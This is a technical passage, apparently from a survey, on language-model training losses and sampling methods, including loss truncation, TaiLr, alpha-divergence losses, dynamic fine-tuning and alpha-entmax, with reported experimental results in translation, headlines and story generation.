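| Loss truncation | Rejection sampling | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

Loss truncation made the headlines about as good as top-k and nucleus sampling did, at a much smaller cost in diversity. For example, given an article about floods in southern Africa, the ordinary model produced "earthquake kills ## in southern africa" under plain sampling, while the loss-truncated model kept to floods. (The dataset replaces digits with # signs.)

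The overall advantage over plain sampling, 0.58 to 0.55, is too small to rely on, because the test covered only 312 articles and chance could move each score by about 0.04. As in the GPT-2 experiment, HUSE also penalises top-k and nucleus sampling heavily for the real texts they cannot produce.

The last row uses sequence-level rejection sampling, a decoder meant for people who want one reliable headline. It generates a set of complete headlines, ranks them by log loss, and picks at random from the tenth with the lowest loss. This is also a form of truncation, but it discards whole texts rather than single tokens.

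Two crowdworkers then rated how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article. Loss truncation with rejection sampling averaged 3.79, beam search 3.51, nucleus sampling 3.42, top-k sampling 3.29 and plain sampling of the ordinary model 2.96. Kang and Hashimoto had set p to 0.4 and k to 2 so that nucleus and top-k sampling would produce about as little variety as the rejection sampler. The real headlines scored only 3.63, perhaps partly because a third of them contain facts from outside the article.

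The comparison does not show how much of this gain came from loss truncation, because it left out both the loss-truncated model without rejection sampling and the ordinary model with rejection sampling.

### Valid examples with high loss

An example can have a high log loss because it is wrong, but also because it is rare, difficult or long. LeBrun and colleagues found that ordinary training already gives rare, well-formed sequences too little probability, and skipping them is likely to make this worse.

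Longer texts tend to have a higher log loss because the loss is summed over tokens, so loss truncation is more likely to discard them. Ji and colleagues applied the method to story writing and got stories of 384 tokens on average, compared with 511 from ordinary training. They attribute this to the method dropping long stories. Loss truncation also had a lower MAUVE score, at 45 out of 100 compared with 56 for ordinary training. They add that it is hard to know when to end the hot start, since the model should be neither too random nor too certain when the method begins to discard examples.

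Dividing each text's loss by its length can solve the first problem, but only if the length excludes padding. The sample code that Kang and Hashimoto released as *loss_dropper* averages the token losses of each sequence. Training programs usually pad the shorter texts in a batch to a common length, and if the average counts the padding as positions with zero loss, it still rises with the length of the text.

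The assumption that invalid examples have a higher loss also fails on some datasets. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, fine-tuned a summarisation model on five datasets and measured the share of outputs that named a person, date, number or similar entity absent from the source. Loss truncation lowered this share on all five, from 69% to 43% on summaries of medical reviews but only from 77% to 73% on BBC news. Before fine-tuning, the losses of valid and invalid examples hardly differed. After one pass through the data, invalid examples had a higher average loss, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them.

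Most of an example's loss comes from ordinary words, which reveal little about whether a date is made up. Flores and Cohan therefore ranked examples by the loss on their named entities alone. This halved the share of outputs with unsupported entities on two datasets, to 21% on the medical reviews and 7% on simplified sentences, but did slightly worse than the original method on the other three. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, deleting every training sentence that named an unsupported entity worked far better than either method. It left unsupported entities in 32% of outputs, compared with 59% for loss truncation. A direct check for errors, where one is available, is better evidence than the loss.

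### TaiLr: weighting tokens

Ji and colleagues moved the correction from examples to tokens, so that one odd word doesn't cost the model an entire story. They prove that the total variation distance between two distributions over texts is at most the sum of the expected distances at each step. A model can therefore reduce a limit on the first by reducing the second. The true next-token distribution is unknown, so they replace it with a mixture of the observed token, with weight γ, and the model's own prediction, with weight 1 − γ. The result is a loss called TaiLr, which multiplies each token's log loss by

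weight = p / (γ + (1 − γ) · p)

where p is the model's current probability for the observed token. The program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. With γ = 0 every weight is 1, which is ordinary log loss, and with γ = 1 the weight is p itself. With γ = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.91 and one with a probability of 0.0001 gets 0.001. A minimum weight prevents the model from ignoring everything early in training, when all its predictions are poor.

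TaiLr has the same gradient as the loss −ln(γ + (1 − γ) · p) / (1 − γ), which stays finite when p is zero. With γ = 0.1, a token with zero probability gives a loss of 2.6 nats instead of an infinite loss. The model therefore no longer has to give every possible token some probability.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, worked out which distribution minimises this loss. It gives tokens with a human probability above 1/N, where N is the size of the vocabulary, more than their human probability, and gives the others less. For rare enough tokens the formula gives a negative number, so the best possible value is zero. If people choose four tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, the distribution that minimises the loss for γ = 0.1 gives them 0.70, 0.30, 0 and 0. In principle, then, TaiLr is a way to train a model to truncate its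 own next-token distribution. In practice a softmax can only approach these zeros, and the tail shrinks slowly, as it does under log loss.

Ji and colleagues tested TaiLr on three tasks, choosing γ separately for each.

| Training | Translation (BLEU) | Headlines (ROUGE-L) | Stories (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 34.3 | 35.7 | 56.4 |
| Loss truncation | 34.5 | 35.9 | 45.4 |
| TaiLr | 35.1 | 36.2 | 64.6 |

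ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures overlap with reference texts. The gains are small for translation and headlines and substantial for stories. But Ji and colleagues generated the stories with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, so the result shows that the method can add to truncation, not that it can replace it. The best γ was about 0.1 for translation and 0.00001 for stories, and performance on stories fell sharply as γ approached 1. Stories have many acceptable continuations, so a low probability is weaker evidence that a token is wrong.

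They also trained models on artificial text from a small network whose true probabilities were known. TaiLr lowered the perplexity of the model's samples under the true distribution from 31.6 to 26.9, and cut the excess error that accumulated during generation from 40% to 9%. When GPT-2 Medium supplied the artificial text, perplexity fell only from 138.4 to 137.6.

TaiLr and loss truncation both treat a low probability as a sign of error. *Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also considers how the model distributes the remaining probability. If a model gives "house" 1%, the word may be perfectly good when the other 99% is spread over a thousand alternatives, but it is more likely a mistake when one other word gets all 99%. The method measures the straight-line distance between the predicted probabilities and a distribution with all its probability on the observed token, and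 training skips tokens whose distance is above a threshold. The distance is 0.99 in the first case and 1.40 in the second, although the log loss is the same. In an experiment that discarded 60% of a translation dataset, selecting sentences by this distance scored 0.88 BLEU points higher than selecting them by loss.

### The alpha-divergence loss: precision or diversity

Verine and colleagues prove that loss truncation maximises precision at a fixed recall of 1 − c. They argue that TaiLr also favours precision, as does GOLD, a 2021 method by Pang and He that weights each token's loss by the square root of its probability. They then generalise GOLD to a loss that can favour either side, with the weight

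weight = p^(1 − α)

| Loss | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| α = 0.5 (GOLD) | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| α = 1 (log loss) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 1.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 40 |

For α above zero, a model with unlimited data and capacity would learn probabilities proportional to the human ones raised to the power 1/α. This is the human distribution at temperature α, so the loss builds a temperature into the model but doesn't truncate its distribution. With α = 0.5, human probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With α = 1.4, the distribution is flatter than the human one.

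The results fit this description. On stories by OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, log loss gave a precision of 81 and a recall of 9, both out of 100. GOLD raised precision to 99 but lowered recall to 0.2. Setting α = 1.4 lowered precision to 54 and raised recall to 12. TaiLr changed little, and its MAUVE score was lower than log loss's (0.087 compared with 0.104), though Ji and colleagues found the reverse with a different model.

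Verine and colleagues point out that if a loss raises recall at the expense of precision, a user can regain precision by lowering the temperature, whereas raising the temperature of an ordinary model seldom recovers much diversity, because it mainly adds probability to the tail. They tested this on short Python programs that answer mathematics questions, measuring recall as the gain in success from 100 attempts instead of one. At each model's best temperature for recall, a Llama model trained with α = 1.4 solved 8.7% of problems on the first attempt and one trained with log loss solved 6.7%, with equal recall. For a perfect model, lowering the temperature would exactly undo the training, so any advantage must come from the way imperfect models err. The gain is modest, and they found these losses less stable than log loss. Unlike loss truncation, their argument favours training for coverage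 and cutting back the tail during generation.

### Fine-tuning losses of 2025 and 2026

Losses that give less weight to unlikely tokens have become popular for fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on examples of a task. The existing model already assigns higher probabilities to plausible tokens than to implausible ones, so its low probabilities are more informative than those of a new model.

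*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces dynamic fine-tuning, which weights each token's log loss by p. This is the same as the alpha-divergence loss with α = 0 and TaiLr with γ = 1, but Wu and colleagues derive it from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own text and learns from a reward. They show that ordinary fine-tuning is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p for matching the example, which becomes very large when p is small. Multiplying by p makes the reward the same for every match.

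Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked mathematics problems raised its average accuracy on five tests from 15.9% to 18.0% with log loss and to 31.6% with dynamic fine-tuning. Weighting whole answers by their probability left accuracy at 15.8%, because a long answer has a tiny probability and so its weighted loss is almost zero. *Forgetting* (2025) likewise found that selecting tokens worked better than selecting whole examples. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 52% with token selection and 48% with example selection.

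The same property is a disadvantage when the model has something new to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%.

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined when each kind of loss works. They compared log loss with the loss 1 − p, which has the same gradient as dynamic fine-tuning. For mathematics, they also tested a log loss that skips every token whose probability is below 0.2, which is token-level loss truncation with a fixed cutoff. The second column below gives the average probability the model assigned to the training tokens before fine-tuning.

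| Task and model | Average probability | Log loss | Log loss, p ≥ 0.2 only | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2% | – | 45.9% |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | – | 0% |

The danger is clearest in the puzzles. Under log loss, the upward push on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, and under the loss 1 − p it is p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, the second push is a hundred times weaker, so a model that starts out giving the correct tokens low probabilities keeps doing so. This is also a reason to be cautious about training from scratch with such losses, though *Beyond Log Likelihood* suggests that they may be useful late in pretraining, when the model is already strong and the web data is noisy.

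In mathematics, the least likely tenth of the tokens caused most of the damage under log loss. Training on only the most likely tenth gave the best results, even though the model could already predict those tokens. It can't have learned much new mathematics from them, so much of the gain may come from a sharper distribution. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by sampling at temperature 1, where sharpening helps. A lower temperature might have given the log-loss model some of the same benefit.

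*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that dynamic fine-tuning, continued to its limit, puts all the probability on the single most likely next token in the data. This happens because the method maximises the average probability of the observed token, which is highest when the most likely token gets all the probability. A model at that limit would decode greedily under any sampling rule, which is tolerable for a calculation with one answer but would ruin a story.

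Developers therefore limit how much fine-tuning can change the model. Writer's *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 744-billion-parameter model with the weight p and a penalty on the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model. *PriFT* (2026) lists further variants, including one that reduces the weight of tokens where the model is confident and keeps it where many continuations are plausible. A simpler method, in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), skips tokens with a perplexity above about 2.5 (a probability below about 0.4). This removed 20% to 24% of the tokens and almost eliminated the loss of the model's other abilities. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar trade-off with synthetic data. Dynamic fine-tuning did better than log loss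 when the examples were too hard for the amount of data available, but it had trouble fitting highly complex data.

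## Alpha-entmax: training a model that can assign zero probability

Loss truncation and TaiLr change what a model learns from its data but keep the softmax, so tail probabilities can shrink without reaching zero. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Peters, Niculae and Martins, 2019) replaced the softmax with alpha-entmax, a family of functions from logits to probabilities. A parameter α controls how readily a token gets a probability of exactly zero. Alpha-entmax has a matching loss, so a model can learn during training which tokens to exclude. Martins and colleagues then tried it on GPT-2 as an alternative to nucleus sampling.

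### Why softmax never reaches zero

Softmax is the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all the distributions p over the vocabulary, it is the one that maximises

sum of p(x) · z(x) + H(p)

where z(x) is the logit of token x and H(p) is the entropy, minus the sum of p(x) · ln p(x). The first term is largest when the token with the highest logit has all the probability, and the second when every token has the same probability.

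The entropy term keeps every probability above zero. A token with probability p adds −p · ln p to the entropy, and the slope of this function grows without limit as p approaches zero. A small enough increase from zero therefore always raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the first term, however low the token's logit is. Ji and colleagues make this point in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*.

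Alpha-entmax solves the same problem with a different entropy, which Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988:

H_α(p) = (1 − sum of p(x)^α) / (α · (α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the entropy term in the objective becomes Shannon entropy and alpha-entmax becomes softmax. For α above 1, the entropy term has a finite slope at zero probability, so giving any probability to a token with a low enough logit would lower the objective, and the token gets zero. At α = 2, alpha-entmax is sparsemax, the subject of *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, which treats the logits as a point in space and returns the nearest probability distribution. As α grows without limit, all the probability goes to the top token, as in greedy decoding.

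Alpha-entmax can also replace softmax in parts of a network other than the output layer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses it in attention to determine which earlier tokens a model draws information from.

### The threshold

At the solution, moving a little probability from one kept token to another cannot improve the total. This condition leads to a formula for the probabilities:

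p(x) = max(0, (α − 1) · z(x) − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ is the only value that makes the probabilities sum to one. A token gets zero probability if its (α − 1) · z(x) is at or below τ.

With α = 1.5 the exponent is 2, and a quadratic equation gives the threshold. The four tokens from the nucleus sampling example, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, show how this works:

1. Multiply the logits by α − 1, which gives 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5.
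2. Suppose that only a is kept. Then (1 − τ)² = 1, so τ = 0. But b's value of 0.5 is above this threshold, so the supposition is wrong.
3. Suppose that a and b are kept. Then (1 − τ)² + (0.5 − τ)² = 1, so τ = 0.0886. The values for c and d are below this threshold, as they should be.
4. The probabilities are 0.9114² = 0.831 for a, 0.4114² = 0.169 for b, and zero for c and d.

The optimisation problem also gives c zero probability. Adding a small amount of probability to a token raises the total at a rate equal to the token's logit plus the slope of its entropy term. This rate is 1.51 for a and b but only 0 + 1.33 = 1.33 for c, so moving probability from them to c would lower the total.

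| Token | Logit | Softmax (α = 1) | α = 1.2 | α = 1.5 | Sparsemax (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.644 | 0.730 | 0.831 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0.237 | 0.220 | 0.169 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.087 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −1 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

Alpha-entmax also changes the balance among the tokens it keeps. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 also keeps a and b, but a is still 2.7 times as likely as b, compared with 4.9 times under alpha-entmax with α = 1.5. Alpha-entmax probabilities fall gradually to zero near the threshold, whereas a truncation rule cuts them off abruptly.

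Under this formula, a token gets zero probability if its logit is at least m^(α − 1) / (α − 1) below the top token's, where m is the top token's probability. For α = 1.2, this distance is about 5 when the top token has nearly all the probability, and about 2 when it has 1%. Softmax would give a token whose logit is 5 lower about 0.7% of the top token's probability, so when one token dominates, alpha-entmax with α = 1.2 cuts about as much as min-p sampling with a fraction of 0.007.

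The number of tokens that survive depends on the scale of the logits as well as on α. *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (2025) notes that temperature controls the sparsity of the output. With α = 1.5 and a temperature of 2, all four tokens in the example survive, and d has a probability of 0.2%. During training, a network can learn how many tokens to keep in each context by moving its logits closer together or further apart.

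### The entmax loss

Log loss does not work with alpha-entmax because it becomes infinite whenever the observed token has zero probability. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that a loss calculated only from the probabilities gives such a token's logit no gradient, since a small change in the logit leaves the probability at zero. The model could not learn to raise the probability of tokens it had wrongly excluded.

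Peters and colleagues therefore calculate the loss from the logits as well:

loss = [ sum of p(x) · z(x) + H_α(p) ] − z(observed token)

The part in brackets is the maximum from the optimisation problem, a smoothed version of the highest logit. The loss measures how far the observed token's logit falls below this smoothed maximum. With α = 1, the formula is ordinary log loss. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) gives a general recipe for deriving a matching loss from any suitable entropy, and the formula is one case of it.

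In the example, the bracket is 2.44 for softmax, 2.06 for α = 1.5 and 2 for sparsemax. Subtracting each token's logit gives its loss:

| Observed token | Log loss | Entmax loss, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0 |
| b | 1.44 | 1.06 | 1 |
| c | 2.44 | 2.06 | 2 |
| d | 3.44 | 3.06 | 3 |

With α = 1.5, token c has zero probability, but observing it gives a finite loss of 2.06, less than its log loss of 2.44.

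As with log loss, the gradient is the predicted distribution minus a distribution that puts all probability on the observed token. If c is observed, an update raises c's logit in proportion to 1, lowers a's in proportion to 0.831 and b's in proportion to 0.169, and leaves d's unchanged. Repeated updates bring c above the threshold, where it regains some probability.

By the same formula, the entmax loss pushes down an individual tail token no harder than log loss does, but under entmax the token's probability can reach zero. With α = 1.2, a token with a probability of one in five million has a logit only 0.23 above the level at which its probability becomes zero. When one token has nearly all the probability, raising that token's logit by about 0.23 removes all such tail tokens at once. Under softmax, the same change would reduce their probabilities by only a fifth.

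The loss also has a margin, meaning that it is zero once the observed token's logit exceeds every other by at least 1/(α − 1). This margin is 5 for α = 1.2, 2 for α = 1.5 and 1 for sparsemax. Training then stops changing the logits at that position. Log loss has no margin because it is zero only if the observed token has probability 1, which softmax can never assign.

### The best prediction under the entmax loss

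With unlimited data and capacity, the alpha-entmax loss does not teach a model to leave out rare but legitimate tokens, even though it allows zero probabilities. If q is the true distribution of the next token and p is the model's, the gradient for each token x, averaged over q, is p(x) − q(x). This is zero for every token only when p equals q, and because the loss is convex in the logits, that is where it reaches its minimum. Blondel and colleagues prove the result for their whole family of losses. An ideal alpha-entmax model would therefore exclude only tokens that nobody would ever write, and unlike softmax it could do so with finite logits.

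Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest forecast has a better expected score than any other. Shao and colleagues show that when the model assigns the observed token a nonzero probability, the entmax loss is a rescaled version of a known rule, the α-power score. With α = 2, the α-power score is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts.

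The entmax loss and the power score are no longer equivalent when the observed token has zero probability. On the scale of the entmax loss with α = 1.5, the power score gives a loss of 1.88 for both c and d. The entmax loss adds the amount by which the token's logit falls short of the level needed for a positive probability, 0.18 for c and 1.18 for d. This term provides the gradient that a loss based on probabilities alone would lack.

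Log loss and the entmax loss thus have the same ideal model, but they penalise departures from it differently. Suppose one token follows a context 99% of the time and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over 50,000 other tokens. The ideal prediction gives every token some probability, and its average entmax loss with α = 1.2 is 0.048. A model could instead give the main token all the probability by scoring it exactly 5 above every other token. Its loss would be 0 in 99% of cases and 5 in the rest, or 0.050 on average. Dropping the whole tail would raise the average entmax loss by only 0.002, but it would make the average log loss infinite.

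The entmax loss therefore changes the errors a limited model makes. The model can assign zero probability to tokens it cannot predict well with almost no increase in loss, so training puts little pressure on it to spread probability across them. This applies to rare but suitable words as much as to absurd ones, so the entmax loss does less than log loss to correct the underestimation of rare sequences that LeBrun and colleagues measured.

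Two losses can have the same ideal model but differ in how well they work for training. Shao and colleagues trained ordinary softmax models for translation and summarisation with log loss, the Brier score and a third strictly proper rule. When trained from scratch, the models using log loss learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, while those using the Brier score gave the worst. They suggest that log loss benefited from larger gradients early in training and from other settings that had been tuned for it. But when they trained an English–German translation model with log loss and then switched to the Brier score, its BLEU score rose from 27.6 to 28.0, even though its log loss became much worse. This supports using alternatives to log loss for fine-tuning, as Martins and colleagues did.

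### Three measures that allow zeros

Ordinary perplexity cannot compare models that rule words out, so Martins and colleagues proposed three other measures, all calculated on human text.

The first, ε-perplexity, adds a small number ε to every token's probability, rescales the total to one and then computes perplexity. This mixes the model's distribution with uniform noise, the reverse of what truncation does according to Hewitt and colleagues. Each method is scored with the ε that gives it the lowest perplexity. A truncated model still scores badly if it cuts many words that people use, but its score is finite. The drawback, which Martins and colleagues acknowledge, is that ε-perplexity evaluates a smoothed model and not the one that generates the text.

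The sparsemax score needs no smoothing:

score = p(observed token) + ½ · (1 − sum of p(x)²)

The sparsemax score equals 1 minus half the squared Euclidean distance between the predicted distribution and one that puts all its probability on the observed token. It is a rescaled Brier score, so its expected value is highest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, but the useful range is narrow because a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary already scores 0.5. For greedy decoding, the score is the share of tokens predicted correctly. With GPT-2 that share was 49% to 50%, slightly below the score of the uniform guess.

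The third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the prediction and the observed token with an equal mixture of the two. It depends only on the probability given to the observed token, and runs from 0 when that probability is 1 to 0.69 when it is 0. Shao and colleagues cite a proof that any proper rule that depends only on this probability is equivalent to the log score. The divergence is therefore not proper, so a dishonest forecast sometimes scores better on average than the honest one. Suppose that people choose one token half the time and otherwise choose among thousands of rare ones. The honest forecast has an average divergence of about 0.45, while putting all the probability on the top token gives 0.35, a lower and therefore better score. In the experiment, greedy decoding had the best divergence on all three datasets.

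### GPT-2 fine-tuned with the entmax loss

Martins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) on two collections of Wikipedia articles (2 million and 100 million tokens) and one of books (800 million tokens). They trained one copy with log loss and used the usual decoding rules, then trained another with the entmax loss and sampled directly from its output. For comparison, they also tried unlikelihood training, which penalises a model for predicting tokens already in the context. They tried four values of α between 1.1 and 1.5 and chose 1.2 for Wikipedia and 1.3 for books.

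These are the results on the larger Wikipedia collection. Repetition is the share of predicted tokens that occurred in the preceding text, averaged over windows of 16 to 512 tokens. A higher sparsemax score is better, and lower is better for ε-perplexity, divergence and repetition.

| Method | ε-perplexity | Sparsemax score | Divergence | Repetition | Tokens kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
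| Plain softmax | 13.29 | 0.683 | 0.375 | 0.349 | 50,257 |
| Temperature 0.95 | 13.65 | 0.682 | 0.368 | 0.359 | 50,257 |
| Greedy decoding | 512.50 | 0.499 | 0.355 | 0.450 | 1 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 21.90 | 0.683 | 0.364 | 0.373 | 50 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 15.51 | 0.686 | 0.370 | 0.357 | 562 |
| Unlikelihood training | 610.06 | 0.471 | 0.366 | 0.410 | – |
| Entmax, α = 1.2 | 13.23 | 0.694 | 0.373 | 0.346 | 2,532 |

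Entmax did better than nucleus sampling on every measure except the divergence, which is unreliable. But plain softmax did almost as well as entmax. Their ε-perplexities differed by less than 1% here and by about 1% on books, and softmax was clearly better on the small Wikipedia collection, with an ε-perplexity of 12.74 compared with 13.91 for entmax. Their repetition rates were nearly the same.

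Entmax's clearest advantage over softmax is in the sparsemax score, but this comparison is biased towards entmax. Sparsemax is entmax with α = 2, so the entmax model had trained on an objective closely related to the score. Martins and colleagues also used sparsemax scores on validation data to select the models they reported.

The entmax model kept more tokens than nucleus sampling did, with a mean of 2,532 (about 5% of the vocabulary) compared with 562, and a median of 1,210 compared with 210. Cutting fewer of the words that people use is enough to explain its better ε-perplexity. Nucleus sampling with a higher p would also have cut fewer of these words, but the highest value in the search was 0.97.

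As another explanation for the advantage over nucleus sampling, Martins and colleagues suggest that entmax adapts better to the context. They cite the standard deviation of the number of tokens kept, which was 2,643 for entmax and 1,187 for nucleus sampling. However, larger counts usually vary by larger amounts, and relative to its average, the entmax count varied only half as much as the nucleus count.

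A model can keep many tokens while giving the tail little probability. With α = 1.2, a token's probability is the fifth power of its distance above the threshold, which probably left many of the 2,532 tokens with almost none. The number of tokens kept is therefore not enough to tell which method was more likely to pick a bad word.

### Swapping the loss and the sampler

Martins and colleagues tested whether the sampling method had to match the training loss. They applied entmax sampling to the model trained with log loss, and top-k and nucleus sampling to the model trained with the entmax loss. These results are also for the larger Wikipedia collection.

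| Training | Sampling | ε-perplexity | Sparsemax score | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Top-k | 21.90 | 0.683 | 0.373 |
| Log loss | Nucleus | 15.51 | 0.686 | 0.357 |
| Log loss | Entmax | 20.69 | 0.670 | 0.365 |
| Entmax loss | Top-k | 46.58 | 0.677 | 0.364 |
| Entmax loss | Nucleus | 43.19 | 0.668 | 0.350 |
| Entmax loss | Entmax | 13.23 | 0.694 | 0.346 |

They conclude that entmax did well because it removes the mismatch between a dense distribution in training and a sparse one in generation. The table shows that entmax training and entmax sampling should be used together, but not that learning with zero probabilities is what helped. Plain softmax sampling from the log-loss model has no mismatch either, and its ε-perplexity was 13.29.

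The poor results for mixed pairs may come largely from the scale of the logits. With α = 1.2, increasing the correct token's lead beyond 5 does not reduce the loss. If the logits of the other 50,256 tokens were all exactly 5 lower, alpha-entmax would give the correct token 100% of the probability, but softmax would give it only 0.3%. Top-k and nucleus sampling normally start from softmax probabilities, which would be much too flat for a model trained this way. GPT-2's earlier training with log loss had probably left wider gaps than this, so the effect was less extreme. A lower temperature might have partly corrected it.

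Ji and colleagues, in their paper on decoding as optimisation, propose applying sparsemax to an ordinary model to truncate its distribution automatically. The third row gives results for a similar idea, entmax sampling from a model trained with log loss, which had a worse ε-perplexity and a lower sparsemax score than nucleus sampling.

### Ratings of stories and conversations

These measures don't assess the text the models write, so Martins and colleagues also collected human ratings from 1 to 5. For stories, they gave the models trained on books the first 50 words of each of 100 stories from the Reddit collection that Fan and colleagues had used, and five crowdworkers rated each continuation. For conversations, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on dialogues in which people play assigned characters, this time with α = 1.5. Twelve volunteers each held 30 conversations, spread over the four methods.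 Coherence means fitting the opening and staying consistent for stories, and staying in character without contradictions for conversations.

| Method | Stories: fluency | Stories: coherence | Stories: engagement | Conversations: fluency | Conversations: coherence | Conversations: engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Top-k | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
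| Nucleus | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Entmax | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The entmax models were more engaging than those with nucleus sampling, by 0.4 points for stories and 0.6 for conversations. These are the strongest results in the paper, although the conversation result comes from only twelve people.

The ratings suggest that variety mattered more than the removal of bad words. Fewer absurd words should make text more fluent, but entmax and nucleus sampling had the same fluency scores. Entmax's vocabulary was more varied, with 14,702 different words in its continuations of 1,000 stories, compared with 12,008 for nucleus sampling and 15,377 in the human versions.

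A less strict nucleus sampler would also have produced more variety. Martins and colleagues chose p = 0.9 for both books and conversations, which is at the low end of the usual range. They based that choice on the sparsemax score, a weak guide to how engaging a story is. They also left plain sampling out of the human ratings, citing earlier work that had shown it to produce degenerate text, although plain softmax had come closest to entmax on the automatic measures. The ratings therefore cannot show whether the benefit came from a learned cut or a milder one.

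The sparse training was also brief. The entmax model started from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained with log loss, and was then fine-tuned on the books for at most one pass. It did most of its learning about which words suit a context before it could assign any word zero probability.

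## Sparse losses in translation and in larger language models

Peters and colleagues introduced entmax in translation models a year before the GPT-2 experiment. Translation suits a sparse output layer because the source sentence usually leaves few reasonable choices for the next word. The tail also causes an odd problem in translation, where a tiny probability on the end-of-sequence token at the first step can make the empty string the most probable translation.

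### Why the most probable translation is often empty

Beam search examines only a few of the possible translations, so it cannot establish which one is most probable under the model. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that finds the most probable translation. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so the search discards any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one.

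They used exact search to translate 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, and beam search with ten beams scored 30.3. Beam search never returned an empty translation, but only because it failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. In three models with other designs, the empty string was the most probable translation for 26% to 48% of sentences.

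Empty translations, like GPT-2's empty continuations, can be the most probable output because any long text has a low probability. If a model gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.6, a 25-token translation has a probability of about 2.8 in a million, and a 40-token one about 1.3 in a billion. The empty translation is more probable than such a translation whenever the end-of-sequence token has a higher probability at the first step. In Stahlberg and Byrne's results, the empty translation was the most probable one for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

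If the best first word has a probability of 0.5, softmax keeps the end token below these figures only when the end token's logit is lower than that word's by at least 12 for the shorter sentence and 20 for the longer one. With the best word at the same probability, entmax with α = 1.5 gives the end token a probability of exactly zero once its logit is 1.4 lower, which rules out the empty translation for a sentence of any length.

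Ruling out the empty string does not remove the bias toward short outputs, though. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable ones were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for beam search on the same sentences. The model ranked translations well only when they were the same length.

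### Translation with entmax

Peters and colleagues trained recurrent networks with α = 1.5, which beat softmax in all six translation directions they tried. The gain was 0.6 to 1.0 BLEU points in four of them: English to Romanian, Romanian to English, English to German, and English to Japanese. Sparsemax (α = 2) did worse than softmax in three of these four. The researchers had changed the network's attention as well as its output. When they varied the two separately for German to English, the output made much more difference, with the best α near 1.33.

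The German–English model gave nonzero probability to 16 of its 17,993 tokens on average. At many steps it kept a single word, and at others a few near-synonyms such as "view", "look" and "glimpse". The entmax version of GPT-2 kept far more tokens, but it had a lower α and no source sentence to narrow the choice.

They also tested word inflection, where the model spells out a form such as the past participle of a given verb. The best model put all its probability on one spelling in 81% of the validation examples. In 87%, the beam contained every spelling with a nonzero probability, so beam search was certain to have found the most probable one. But the model could still rank a wrong spelling first. For the past participle of "draw", it gave 66% to "drawed" and 32% to "drawn".

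In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, Peters and Martins (2021) directly tested the empty string with Transformers, the design behind most current language models. They also studied label smoothing, a common technique for training translation models. To discourage overconfidence, it takes a share ε of the target probability from the observed token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary.

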